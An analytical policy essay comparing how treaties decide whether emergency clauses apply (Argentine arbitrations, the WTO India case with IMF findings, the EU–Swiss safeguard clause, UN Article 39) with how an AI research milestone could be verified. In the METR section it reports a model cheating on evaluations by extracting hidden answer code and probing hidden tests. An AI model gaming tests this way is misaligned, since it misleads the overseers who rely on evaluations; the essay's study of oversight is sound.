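The comparison between the two systems is imperfect because they handled different kinds of dispute. The arbitrators were dividing the cost of one financial crisis between a government and foreign companies, while the European Court has mostly dealt with political violence and personal liberty. But the Argentine awards show what can happen when nobody has the authority to settle what a clause means. In 2002 Argentina could not have known whether it would have to prove that it had no alternative, or whether its policies in the 1990s would count against it. By contrast, Britain in 2001 could consult a forty-year-old definition and a settled statement of how much latitude the Court would give it.

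The European Court judges the emergency separately from the response, so it can accept that an emergency exists and still reject a measure taken to meet it. Britain kept its right to declare an emergency and lost only one badly designed measure. Under the CMS tribunal's reading, the "only way" test could defeat Argentina's whole defense because economists could name another policy. A finding that the government had contributed to the crisis was also enough to defeat the defense.

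Strasbourg's approach does less to stop a government from declaring an emergency too readily. Its closer review of emergency measures also works best when a country's courts have already examined the evidence, as the House of Lords had in *A. and Others*. International judges would have much less to rely on if a government had silenced its courts or if the relevant facts had never reached them.

A treaty can have a standing court whose judges do not defer to governments, and tribunals can defer without one. A permanent appeal body could have given Article XI one strict meaning, and Argentina would have known the rule even without deference. The Continental tribunal allowed Argentina a margin of appreciation in 2008, citing the pressure on governments in a crisis, but its decision did not bind other tribunals.

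## Conditions decided with an outside body's finding

The tribunals in Argentina's cases had to judge for themselves how severe its financial crisis was, and they disagreed. When a country is short of foreign currency, the GATT brings in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors countries' finances. When the United States challenged India's import restrictions at the WTO in 1997, the IMF supplied figures and its view of India's reserves, and a panel drew the legal conclusion. A planned safeguard clause between the European Union and Switzerland would have arbitrators both assess the facts and draw the legal conclusion. Under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, the governments on the Security Council vote on whether the article's conditions are met.

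### A shortage of reserves as the trigger

The GATT generally forbids quotas and similar limits on imports. Section B of Article XVIII makes an exception for developing countries that need to protect their monetary reserves, the foreign currency and similar assets they use to pay for imports and foreign debts. Paragraph 9 limits the restrictions to what is necessary to stop a serious decline in reserves, prevent a threatened one, or rebuild inadequate reserves at a reasonable rate. Paragraph 11 requires the country to relax the restrictions as conditions improve and remove them once conditions no longer justify them.

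India had restricted imports on such grounds since 1950. According to the WTO panel's report, *India* (1999), a crisis in 1990 and 1991 depleted India's reserves. They then recovered, but in 1997 India still restricted goods in 2,714 tariff categories. In January 1997 the IMF told the WTO committee of member governments that reviews such measures that India's reserves were not inadequate and did not face a serious decline. India offered to remove the restrictions over nine years, and then over seven. Several governments wanted faster removal, and the committee ended its talks without a consensus. All the governments that had complained except the United States later settled for six years, including Canada and Switzerland. On 18 November 1997 the WTO set up a panel to hear the United States' complaint.

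The panel assessed India's reserves as of that day, partly because economic data arrive with a delay and it might have had no figures for a later date. It therefore did not count the sanctions that foreign governments imposed, or the aid they postponed, after India's nuclear tests in 1998. The panel noted that nobody had foreseen these measures in November 1997.

### The Fund's figures

Under Article XV:2, WTO members must consult the Fund about reserves in these cases and accept its statistical findings. They must also accept its determination of what constitutes a serious decline in reserves, a very low level of reserves or a reasonable rate of increase. The members still make the "final decision" on whether a country may restrict imports.

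The panel sent the Fund its questions on 3 July 1998, and the Fund answered two weeks later. India held $25.1 billion in foreign currency reserves, excluding gold, on 21 November 1997, the nearest date with data. That was $5.6 billion more than a year earlier and enough to pay for about six months of imports. To judge how much India needed, the Fund added up the money that could leave the country quickly, which was short-term debt and foreigners' portfolio investments, such as shares. The total was about $16 billion, and the Fund would have regarded a fall in reserves to significantly below that level as serious. It acknowledged that such assessments involve a "considerable degree of subjective judgment".

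India proposed four other ways to measure adequacy.

| Measure | Reserves needed | Was $25.1 billion enough? |
|---|---|---|
| IMF: short-term debt plus portfolio investment | About $16 billion | Yes |
| India: six months of imports | $22 billion | Yes |
| India: three months of imports, half of debt payments, and a further month's trade | More than $22 billion | Yes |
| India: short-term debt and portfolio investment no more than 60 percent of reserves | More than $27 billion | No |
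| India: foreign assets equal to at least 40 percent, and ideally 70 percent, of the currency | $16 billion, ideally $28 billion | Above the minimum, below the ideal |

Reserves clearly failed only one of India's own four tests, by about 7 percent, and India did not explain why that test was better than the others. The panel also had the annual report of India's central bank, which had found in August 1997 that reserves were comfortable "by any criteria". This was probably the most damaging evidence, because it came from an Indian institution before the panel existed. India replied that the bank later had to change its monetary policy to defend the rupee. The panel said this alone did not show a serious decline, and found that India's reserves were neither inadequate nor under threat.

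### How far the panel relied on the Fund

The United States argued that Article XV:2 required the whole WTO, including its panels, to accept the Fund's findings, while India argued that the duty applied only to the committee and the General Council. The panel avoided the question. It consulted the Fund under a panel's general right to seek expert advice, and said that it had to make its own objective assessment of the facts whatever Article XV:2 meant. It compared the Fund's main conclusions with the other evidence and accepted them.

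India complained on appeal that the panel had handed its judicial work to the Fund. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed in its August 1999 report, also titled *India* (1999). It said the panel had given "considerable weight" to the Fund's views but had assessed them critically and considered other data. Nobody had appealed the panel's decision to leave Article XV:2 aside, so the Appellate Body took no position on it. The case shows that a panel may rely heavily on the Fund, but leaves open whether a panel must accept the Fund's findings.

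The panel and the Fund divided the work less clearly than the Appellate Body's account suggests. Besides asking the Fund for numbers, the panel asked whether India was experiencing or facing "a serious decline in its monetary reserves", which is the treaty's own test. The Fund answered that India was not. With only that answer, the panel would have had little left to decide, but it could check the answer against the central bank's report and India's four measures.

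The panel had less to check in India's other defense. A note to Article XVIII lets a country keep its restrictions if removing them would "thereupon" bring the shortage back. India estimated that its yearly import bill, then $43.5 billion, could have been $30.6 billion higher without the restrictions. The panel answered that higher imports would not necessarily reduce reserves, since open markets might also attract foreign capital. The Fund could not rule out a temporary decline in reserves if India lifted all the restrictions at once, and advised removing them over "a relatively short period". But it thought India could manage without them, and the panel agreed. The panel treated the Fund's advice on timing as guidance on how India should comply, not as a reason to keep the restrictions.

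India objected that the United States had offered no specific evidence of how removing the restrictions immediately would affect India's reserves. The Appellate Body replied that weighing the evidence was the panel's job and outside the scope of an appeal. The forecast received less scrutiny than the level of India's existing reserves, although a forecast is harder to verify.

### India's objections to the Fund's role

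India accepted that the Fund was an authority on reserves but wanted its role kept narrow. It pointed out that Article XV:2 lets the Fund determine "what constitutes" a serious decline, not whether one has occurred. The distinction fits the wording but makes little practical difference, because once the Fund has given a threshold and a current figure, anyone can compare them. India had a stronger argument about the threat of a decline, which Article XV:2 does not mention and which requires a prediction. It noted that almost none of the international lenders or credit rating agencies had accurately predicted the then-recent crisis in South-East Asia.

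India also argued that the Fund's competence was limited to finance, and it regarded the length of a phase-out as a question of trade and development. The reserves a developing country needs depend partly on its development plans, which the GATT requires members to take into account. The United States answered that the Fund reviewed every member's economy annually and could consider development plans then.

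Both sides cited the surcharge that the United States put on imports in 1971. The Fund considered it within the bounds of what was necessary, but the GATT's members found it inappropriate. India concluded that members could depart from the Fund's view. The United States replied that the members had accepted the Fund's finding of financial difficulties and rejected only the remedy. The American reading is more convincing because it matches the division of labor in Article XV:2. The negotiators of 1947 had also declined to adopt an Australian proposal that members give "special weight" to the Fund's opinions instead of accepting its determinations.

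The hardest boundary to draw was between the Fund's findings and its policy advice, and the legal result depended on how lawyers interpreted a few loosely worded sentences by the Fund's economists. The GATT says that no country has to give up its restrictions on the ground that a different development policy would make them unnecessary. The Fund had said that India could manage its finances with macroeconomic policy "alone", but added that this would "need to be complemented" by measures such as agricultural reform. India read the two statements together as a demand for a new development policy. The Appellate Body agreed that requiring agricultural reform would probably have been such a demand, but it accepted the panel's reading that the Fund had not made reform a condition for protecting reserves.

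### Whether a panel could decide at all

On appeal, India mainly argued that the panel should have left the matter to the committee and the General Council. In India's view, panels could examine how a country applied its restrictions, for example whether it discriminated, but only the political bodies could decide whether the country's finances justified them. According to Third World Network, Frieder Roessler, a former head of the GATT's legal division, similarly argued that panels should not pre-empt a political body that has yet to decide, and should only protect members against abuse.

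The Appellate Body rejected this limit. A 1994 understanding on these restrictions allows members to bring disputes over "any matters arising from the application" of them, and the Appellate Body held that this included whether the restrictions were justified. India conceded at the hearing that its principle of "institutional balance" had no explicit basis in the WTO agreement. The Appellate Body added that panels should take the committee's conclusions into account, but the committee had reached none in this case.

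The ruling mattered in practice because the committee, on which India sat, worked by consensus. If only the political bodies could decide, a country could keep its restrictions by refusing to agree to end them. India was reasonably concerned that a government that expects to win before a panel has little reason to accept a gradual timetable in the committee. But India's approach would have left the decision largely with the country that benefited from delay.

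The Appellate Body recommended that the WTO ask India to bring its restrictions into line with its obligations, and India lifted the last of them in April 2001.

### What made the arrangement workable

Because everyone could measure India's reserves, the two governments could accept the figure of $25.1 billion and argue only about how much was enough. That figure was adequate by most of the proposed measures. If the reserves had stood at $19 billion, they would have been adequate by the Fund's measure and too low by three of India's four. The panel would then have had to choose between methods, and would almost certainly have had to decide whether Article XV:2 made the Fund's method binding. A number makes a condition easier to check, but the parties also need to agree on the threshold or on who sets it.

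The Fund also had the data before the dispute began, and its view was already on record because it had advised the WTO committee on India in 1995 and twice in 1997. Nobody had to inspect India's accounts or rely on figures that one side had prepared for the case. The Fund's neutrality was less certain because the United States, the complainant, had the largest share of its votes. The report from India's central bank reduced that concern by supporting the Fund's conclusion.

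Separating the technical finding from the legal conclusion spared the Fund from having to say whether India had broken the GATT, and the three panelists from having to calculate an adequate level of reserves. It also let India comment on the Fund's answers before the panel ruled, even though the panel's questions had not kept the two tasks fully separate.

### The EU–Swiss safeguard clause

Since 2002 an agreement between Switzerland and the European Union has let their citizens live and work in each other's territory. It already has a safeguard clause, which a new package of agreements would replace with a more detailed one, Article 14a. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) gives the text, which has three main steps:

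1. Either side may claim that the agreement is causing "serious economic or social difficulties" and call a meeting of the joint committee. The committee has 60 days to agree on measures, and may extend the deadline. Both sides sit on it and it acts by consensus.
2. If the committee takes no decision, the side that made the claim may go to an arbitral tribunal, but only over serious economic difficulties. The tribunal must rule within six months of its establishment.
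3. If the tribunal finds that the difficulties are proven and that the agreement caused them, that side may take measures to remedy them. If those measures upset the balance of rights and duties, the other side may take rebalancing measures in return.

A faster procedure covers urgent cases with a risk of very serious economic harm. The joint committee then has only 30 days, and the tribunal can allow interim measures after a first look at the evidence. All measures must be limited to what is strictly necessary, and the committee must discuss them every three months with the aim of ending or narrowing them.

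A government can raise a purely social problem in the committee, where the other side can block any response, but it cannot then take that problem to the tribunal. Switzerland would therefore have to show that crowded trains or a housing shortage had become a serious economic difficulty.

Article 14a lists no indicators, and Switzerland intends to set its own in domestic law. According to Mondaq, these include thresholds for net immigration, cross-border commuters, unemployment and social assistance, and further indicators on areas such as housing and transport. Le News' *Swiss government sets out curbs on free movement* (2025) reports that the government would calculate the thresholds at the national level and that any difficulty must be demonstrably linked to immigration from the EU.

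The Swiss thresholds can guide the government's decision to invoke the clause, but Article 14a does not make them binding on the tribunal. Switzerland could show that unemployment had passed its threshold and still lose, because the tribunal must also find that free movement was the cause. The panel in India's case had an easier task because it could compare India's reserves with its needs without deciding what had made the reserves rise or fall. The Swiss clause also gives no outside body the role the IMF had in India's case, so the arbitrators would have to decide the economic questions as well as the legal ones.

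### If the tribunal rejects the claim

Article 14a gives Switzerland no right to act if it loses before the tribunal. But the Swiss government says it could still take protective measures "on its own initiative", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland Says It Has Power to Cap EU Immigration Unilaterally*. The EU says the clause "will not be unilateral", as quoted in The Local's *How Switzerland must amend its immigration clause to comply with EU* (2025). Both statements can be correct, since Swiss law may allow a step that the treaty forbids.

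The rebalancing measures in Article 14a respond to measures that the tribunal has allowed, so the EU would need another basis for responding to a Swiss measure that it had not allowed. Swissinfo describes retaliation over free movement as only one of the EU's options, and probably not the one it would choose. Switzerland could still limit immigration in practice after a ruling against it, but it would have failed to prove its case and would find it harder to present the EU's response as unfair.

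The clause has not yet been tested. Both sides have signed the package, but Switzerland had not approved it by May 2026. Swissinfo's *Committee calls for double-majority approval of Swiss–EU accords* describes a dispute in parliament over whether the package needs the support of a majority of cantons as well as a majority of voters. The new clause takes effect only after both sides have completed their procedures for all thirteen agreements and protocols listed in the text, so a delay to any of them would delay the clause.

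### Security Council determinations under Article 39

Under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council, a political body, determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then impose sanctions that all member states must apply, or authorize the use of force. A determination needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

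The Charter does not define a threat to the peace or require the Council to consult experts, so the Council can respond to dangers that the drafters did not foresee in 1945. In 1992 it found a threat in Libya's failure to renounce terrorism, and in 2014 it found one in the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. But the Council may fail to act even when the facts are clear. In February 2022 eleven members supported a resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but Russia vetoed it. For the permanent members, Article 39 works much like a self-judging clause, because each can veto a finding against itself or a state it wants to protect.

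Courts provide almost no check on the Security Council's determinations. The International Court of Justice said in 1971 that it had no power of judicial review over the decisions of the UN's political bodies. A court may still examine a determination if its own case depends on it. This happened in 1995, when Duško Tadić challenged the legality of the war crimes tribunal that the Council had created for the former Yugoslavia. The tribunal's appeals chamber said that the Council's discretion was not unlimited. It easily upheld the determination because there had been an armed conflict in the region, so the ruling offers little guidance on a threat whose existence is in doubt.

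## Who decides today that an AI research milestone has been reached

When the United States challenged India's import restrictions, the IMF already had the figures on India's reserves, and both governments accepted them. No outside body holds comparable figures on AI research. The companies that build the most capable systems have most of the data, choose what to measure and announce the results themselves. In 2026 outsiders began to check some of these announcements, but only by invitation, and their conclusions were not binding.

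### Share of the work, length of tasks and speed of progress

A milestone could be based on the share of AI research that AI does. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, publishes such a figure. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic rates research tasks on a scale from the research organization Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

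In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. If a treaty had set its milestone at half of all AI research, Anthropic would have passed it long before August if work at AL3 counted, but would have been only about halfway there if work had to be at AL4 to count. Drafters who choose a percentage therefore also have to say what the AI must do for a task to count.

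A milestone could instead depend on how long a task AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took them about eight hours. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a time horizon of about two seconds, while GPT-5's was around three hours.

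Time horizons are easy to understand, but the tests can become too short. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. A treaty that set its milestone at 100 hours would need tests that did not yet exist. Anthropic also points out that public tests cannot measure how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence for this has to come from inside the companies.

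That speed-up is the third candidate, and probably the one that should matter most to governments, because it affects how much time they have to respond to new risks. It is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to decide what counts as progress and which earlier period to compare it with. If the milestone refers to acceleration caused by AI, someone also has to separate AI's contribution from the effects of extra computing power and better ideas from human researchers.

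### Why 26 percent did not mean a doubling

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September it published the 26 percent figure. It also reported that month, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a document on the model's abilities and risks), that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

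These statements are consistent because the share of work that AI leads does not determine how fast the whole project moves. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI instantly does work that would have taken 26 of them. The other 74 days remain, so the project is only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would also have to help people finish the remaining work in 50 days.

Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. When one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts still limit the overall speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic encountered this limit when Claude began producing code faster than people could review it. The share can also understate the effect of AI, because Claude collaborated on most of the work it did not lead, and that help could have saved a good deal of time.

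The choice of measure would have decided whether a treaty's duties applied. A trigger set at 25 percent of research led by AI would have taken effect based on Anthropic's August figures, but one set at a twofold speed-up would not have if governments had accepted the company's own assessment.

The share also depends on who rates the tasks. Anthropic used its own models, and a newer model might rate the same work differently. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could reproduce the index with their own data and have third parties validate it. Validation would help with biased ratings, but a company could still try to stay below a threshold by requiring a person to approve more of the intermediate steps, which might turn "leads" into "collaborates" without slowing the work much.

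### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI had set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

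The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may receive. According to OpenAI's evidence, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. A stricter definition, such as one that required the system to finish most multi-day tasks without help, might have led to a different answer.

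Other figures in the announcement are better evidence of heavy AI use than of results. By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labor. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown. When OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, high-level planning was still a very small part. People still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

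OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a list of research activities from Epoch AI, while Anthropic rated tasks on Epoch's scale of automation. The two methods measure different things, so nobody could tell from the announcements which company had automated more of its research. An agreement covering several developers would need one method for all of them.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its methods and the weaknesses in its data, and it has said that the law should require companies to track their progress publicly. But it announced the milestone as an achievement, when reaching it imposed no new legal duty. If the announcement had obliged OpenAI to slow down or admit inspectors, the company would have had a reason to conclude that the intern still needed too much help. Its openness in September is therefore weak evidence of how a company would judge itself under a treaty.

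### Three time horizons for one model

Outside testing avoids some of this conflict of interest, but it does not always give a clear answer. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests.

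The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. If an agreement had set its milestone at 40 hours, about one working week, the model would have been below it by the first method and above it by the other two. India and the United States had agreed on the size of India's reserves, but here the figure itself was in doubt.

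It is sensible to count an attempt as a failure when the model steals the answer, because the model has not shown that it can do the task. But it may have been able to do the task honestly, and this standard method can then make it look less capable than it is. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold would therefore benefit from a model that cheated and was caught. An agreement would have to set the scoring rule in advance, and would probably also have to require a new test when too many attempts involved cheating.

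METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This judgment was reasonable, but METR based it partly on other test scores from OpenAI, the company under evaluation, as well as on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review it only for confidential information, and that METR had not changed any conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

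### Open-ended research

Both OpenAI's definition and METR's tests concern tasks whose goal is clear from the start. In much research, the researcher also has to decide which question to ask, which result to trust and when to give up on an idea. AI has improved quickly at tasks with a clear goal. According to Anthropic, models in 2024 reproduced about 20 percent of the published results in a test that supplied the code and data behind each paper. Fifteen months later, models had saturated the test.

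A test of open-ended research would have to be quite different. Testers could, for example, give AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and ask the researchers who wrote them to judge the results. Even if the agents did all the engineering without help, the researchers might reject both results.

If the questions were unpublished, the models would be less likely to have seen the answers in training, and the authors would know the problems well enough to notice mistakes that an automatic test would miss. But two papers would be too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may prefer their own approach to another valid one.

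An agreement would have to say in advance how to treat such a result. If it counted only completed engineering tasks, governments might declare the milestone reached while people still had to do much of the difficult work. Requiring expert approval of open-ended research might delay the declaration too long, because AI can speed up research considerably while people still choose the questions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

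In May, METR (2026) had already raised the risk of reacting too late. It reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used AI, and METR criticized the survey's sample size, its framing and the level of detail in its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before research became fully automated.

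In its next assessment, METR did much more than check the company's reasoning. From 12 August to 29 October it examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic's staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but called that share very uncertain.

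The estimates for Anthropic in the second half of 2026 varied a good deal.

| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Research speed with AI compared with no AI | Significantly faster, but less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | Acceleration in model progress | 1.7 times |
| METR, from benchmark scores | Growth since October 2025 compared with earlier growth | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
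| METR, overall judgment | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Staff polls in October | Self-reported individual productivity | About 12 times |

The staff polls show why an agreement shouldn't rely on what researchers report about themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes them as informal Slack polls. METR treated them as very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

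The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 has another cause. METR's higher figure included new models that Anthropic had not released. An inspector who could test only public models would have measured a smaller acceleration, and might have noticed a milestone months late. Even with better access, METR doubted its own estimate. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Growth during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may also have been unusually slow, so a different baseline could show less acceleration at the same company.

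The wording of a speed-up threshold also matters. Suppose progress has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, so AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. A clause that applies when "progress has doubled" would take effect, but one that applies when "AI has doubled progress" would not. Given METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, the speed-up could be well below or well above either threshold.

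### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

Anthropic sets its own thresholds for automated research in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. METR reviewed how the company had applied them in August and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said it was "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

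Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Her statement had no formal effect. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report in the coming weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The decision therefore stayed with Anthropic, much as a self-judging clause leaves the decision to the state concerned.

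Other researchers could not easily check METR's findings because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence was missing.

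McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is stronger, because publishing the evidence could worsen the problem that an agreement would be meant to control. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR. Governments could reduce this reliance on METR by giving several independent reviewers the full evidence under a duty of confidentiality, so that they could check one another's work.

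METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although the companies give it access and free use of their models. It criticized Anthropic using data that Anthropic had supplied, which is good evidence of its independence. Its access is less secure, because Anthropic invited METR and could decline to do so next time.

### Who can look inside the companies

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 study from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Several arrangements made since could improve this evidence, but few oblige companies to do anything.

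Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access to systems and data comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. They are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of research that Claude leads. OpenAI has pledged to match the commitment. Evaluators with this access could see unreleased models and notice a milestone soon after a company reached it. But the commitment is voluntary, and the evaluators' role does not include the power to decide that a duty has begun.

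The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor who found that a company had passed a milestone could tell the board, but could not use the accord to make the company act.

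Both leading developers have asked for binding rules. OpenAI wants mandatory tracking, and Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing frontier models together with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Trump has rejected new rules and called fears about the technology "a hoax".

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. Such a channel lets one government warn the other when something has gone wrong, but it does not let either inspect the other's laboratories. A government would need to do that to confirm a rival's claim to be below a milestone.

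The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself or through appointed experts, request access to source code and fine developers that do not comply.

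This is close to a reviewable activation clause. A measurable condition creates a presumption, the company can dispute it, and a public authority makes a binding decision that the company can challenge in court. But the Commission's decision is about whether a model poses systemic risk, and the amount of computing power used in training is a poor indicator of how much research the model does.

The Act also leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. METR found the greatest acceleration at Anthropic when it counted unreleased models. A developer that kept its best research model in-house could argue that the Commission had no power to examine it.

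## Ways to write a trigger for an AI milestone

Russia won its transit case because the panel accepted that there was an emergency. A government that invokes a security exception wants the exception's condition to be met, because that frees it from a duty. If an AI research milestone triggered limits on AI development, the government with the most advanced developers would usually want a finding that the milestone had not been reached. It could keep its developers free of the limits by denying that they had reached the milestone, or by saying nothing.

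Good-faith review does not reach a government that stays silent about a milestone. The plausibility test compares a government's measure with the interest it states, and a silent government would have provided neither. A judge can also ask whether a government honestly holds a belief it has declared, but a government that has avoided looking into the matter may have no belief to examine.

A government whose developers are behind may instead gain from an early declaration, if the limits would hold its rival back more than itself. The leading state's incentive also changes once the limits are in force, because it then gains by claiming that the conditions for lifting them have been met. Under a treaty with both kinds of clause, the same government could deny that the conditions for starting the limits have been met and later claim that the conditions for lifting them have, so a safeguard that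 works for the start of the limits may not work for their end.

### A duty to assess, report and give reasons

A treaty can make silence a breach by requiring regular reports. A clause might read:

> Every three months, each party shall assess whether any developer in its territory has reached the milestone, using the method in Annex A and counting unreleased models. Within 14 days it shall report the result, the supporting figures and its reasons. If a party fails to report on time, the other parties shall treat the milestone as reached until it reports.

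The last sentence matters most because it would trigger the limits on the leading state if that state stayed silent. In *Djibouti v. France*, by contrast, France broke its duty to give reasons but kept its right to withhold the file. If the leading state reported that it was below the milestone, a reviewer would have a dated statement and figures to compare with other evidence.

Governments would need to get most of those figures from companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so a lot of automation could happen without outsiders noticing. They find that current mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover this internal use or do not specify what companies must report.

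Chan and colleagues suggest that companies give governments and outside auditors standard reports on the share of research contributions AI produces and how fast algorithms are improving. Companies would also report how they divide research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want the spending figures to estimate whether automation would keep accelerating progress or run into diminishing returns. They also raise the possibility of placing independent auditors inside companies, which they compare to the American nuclear regulator's resident inspectors at power plants.

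A reporting duty would not settle what happens when a report is wrong. A government could accept a company's generous reading of its own figures, or choose the interpretation of "reached" that suited it, so someone must still have the power to dispute the report.

### What the published drafts provide

Proposals for duties triggered by a dangerous capability are a few years old. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes an approach in which a company or regulator picks a "tripwire capability" in advance and takes further precautions if a model has it. Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* applies the idea to states, which would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, would decide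 what counts as too close.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, develop this in more detail. The institutes would set a threshold of computing power and audit models above it while developers were still training them. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make sure development paused. The evidence would come from tests with access to a model's inner workings, and possibly from a "safety case", the developer's argument that the risk is low enough.

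Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the science behind such tests is immature and that the tests cannot certify that a model is safe. They also report that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. This is a serious problem if the leading state wants to deny that a milestone has been reached, because only its own institute would have full access to its developers. That institute's decision would be better informed than a minister's but not much more independent.

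*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits that apply from the start, so no one has to detect a milestone. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. For runs above 10²², the developer's government must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse.

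The draft uses computing power as a proxy for what models can do. Its authors would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Once a government declares a training run, nobody gains by staying silent, because training cannot begin until the inspectors agree.

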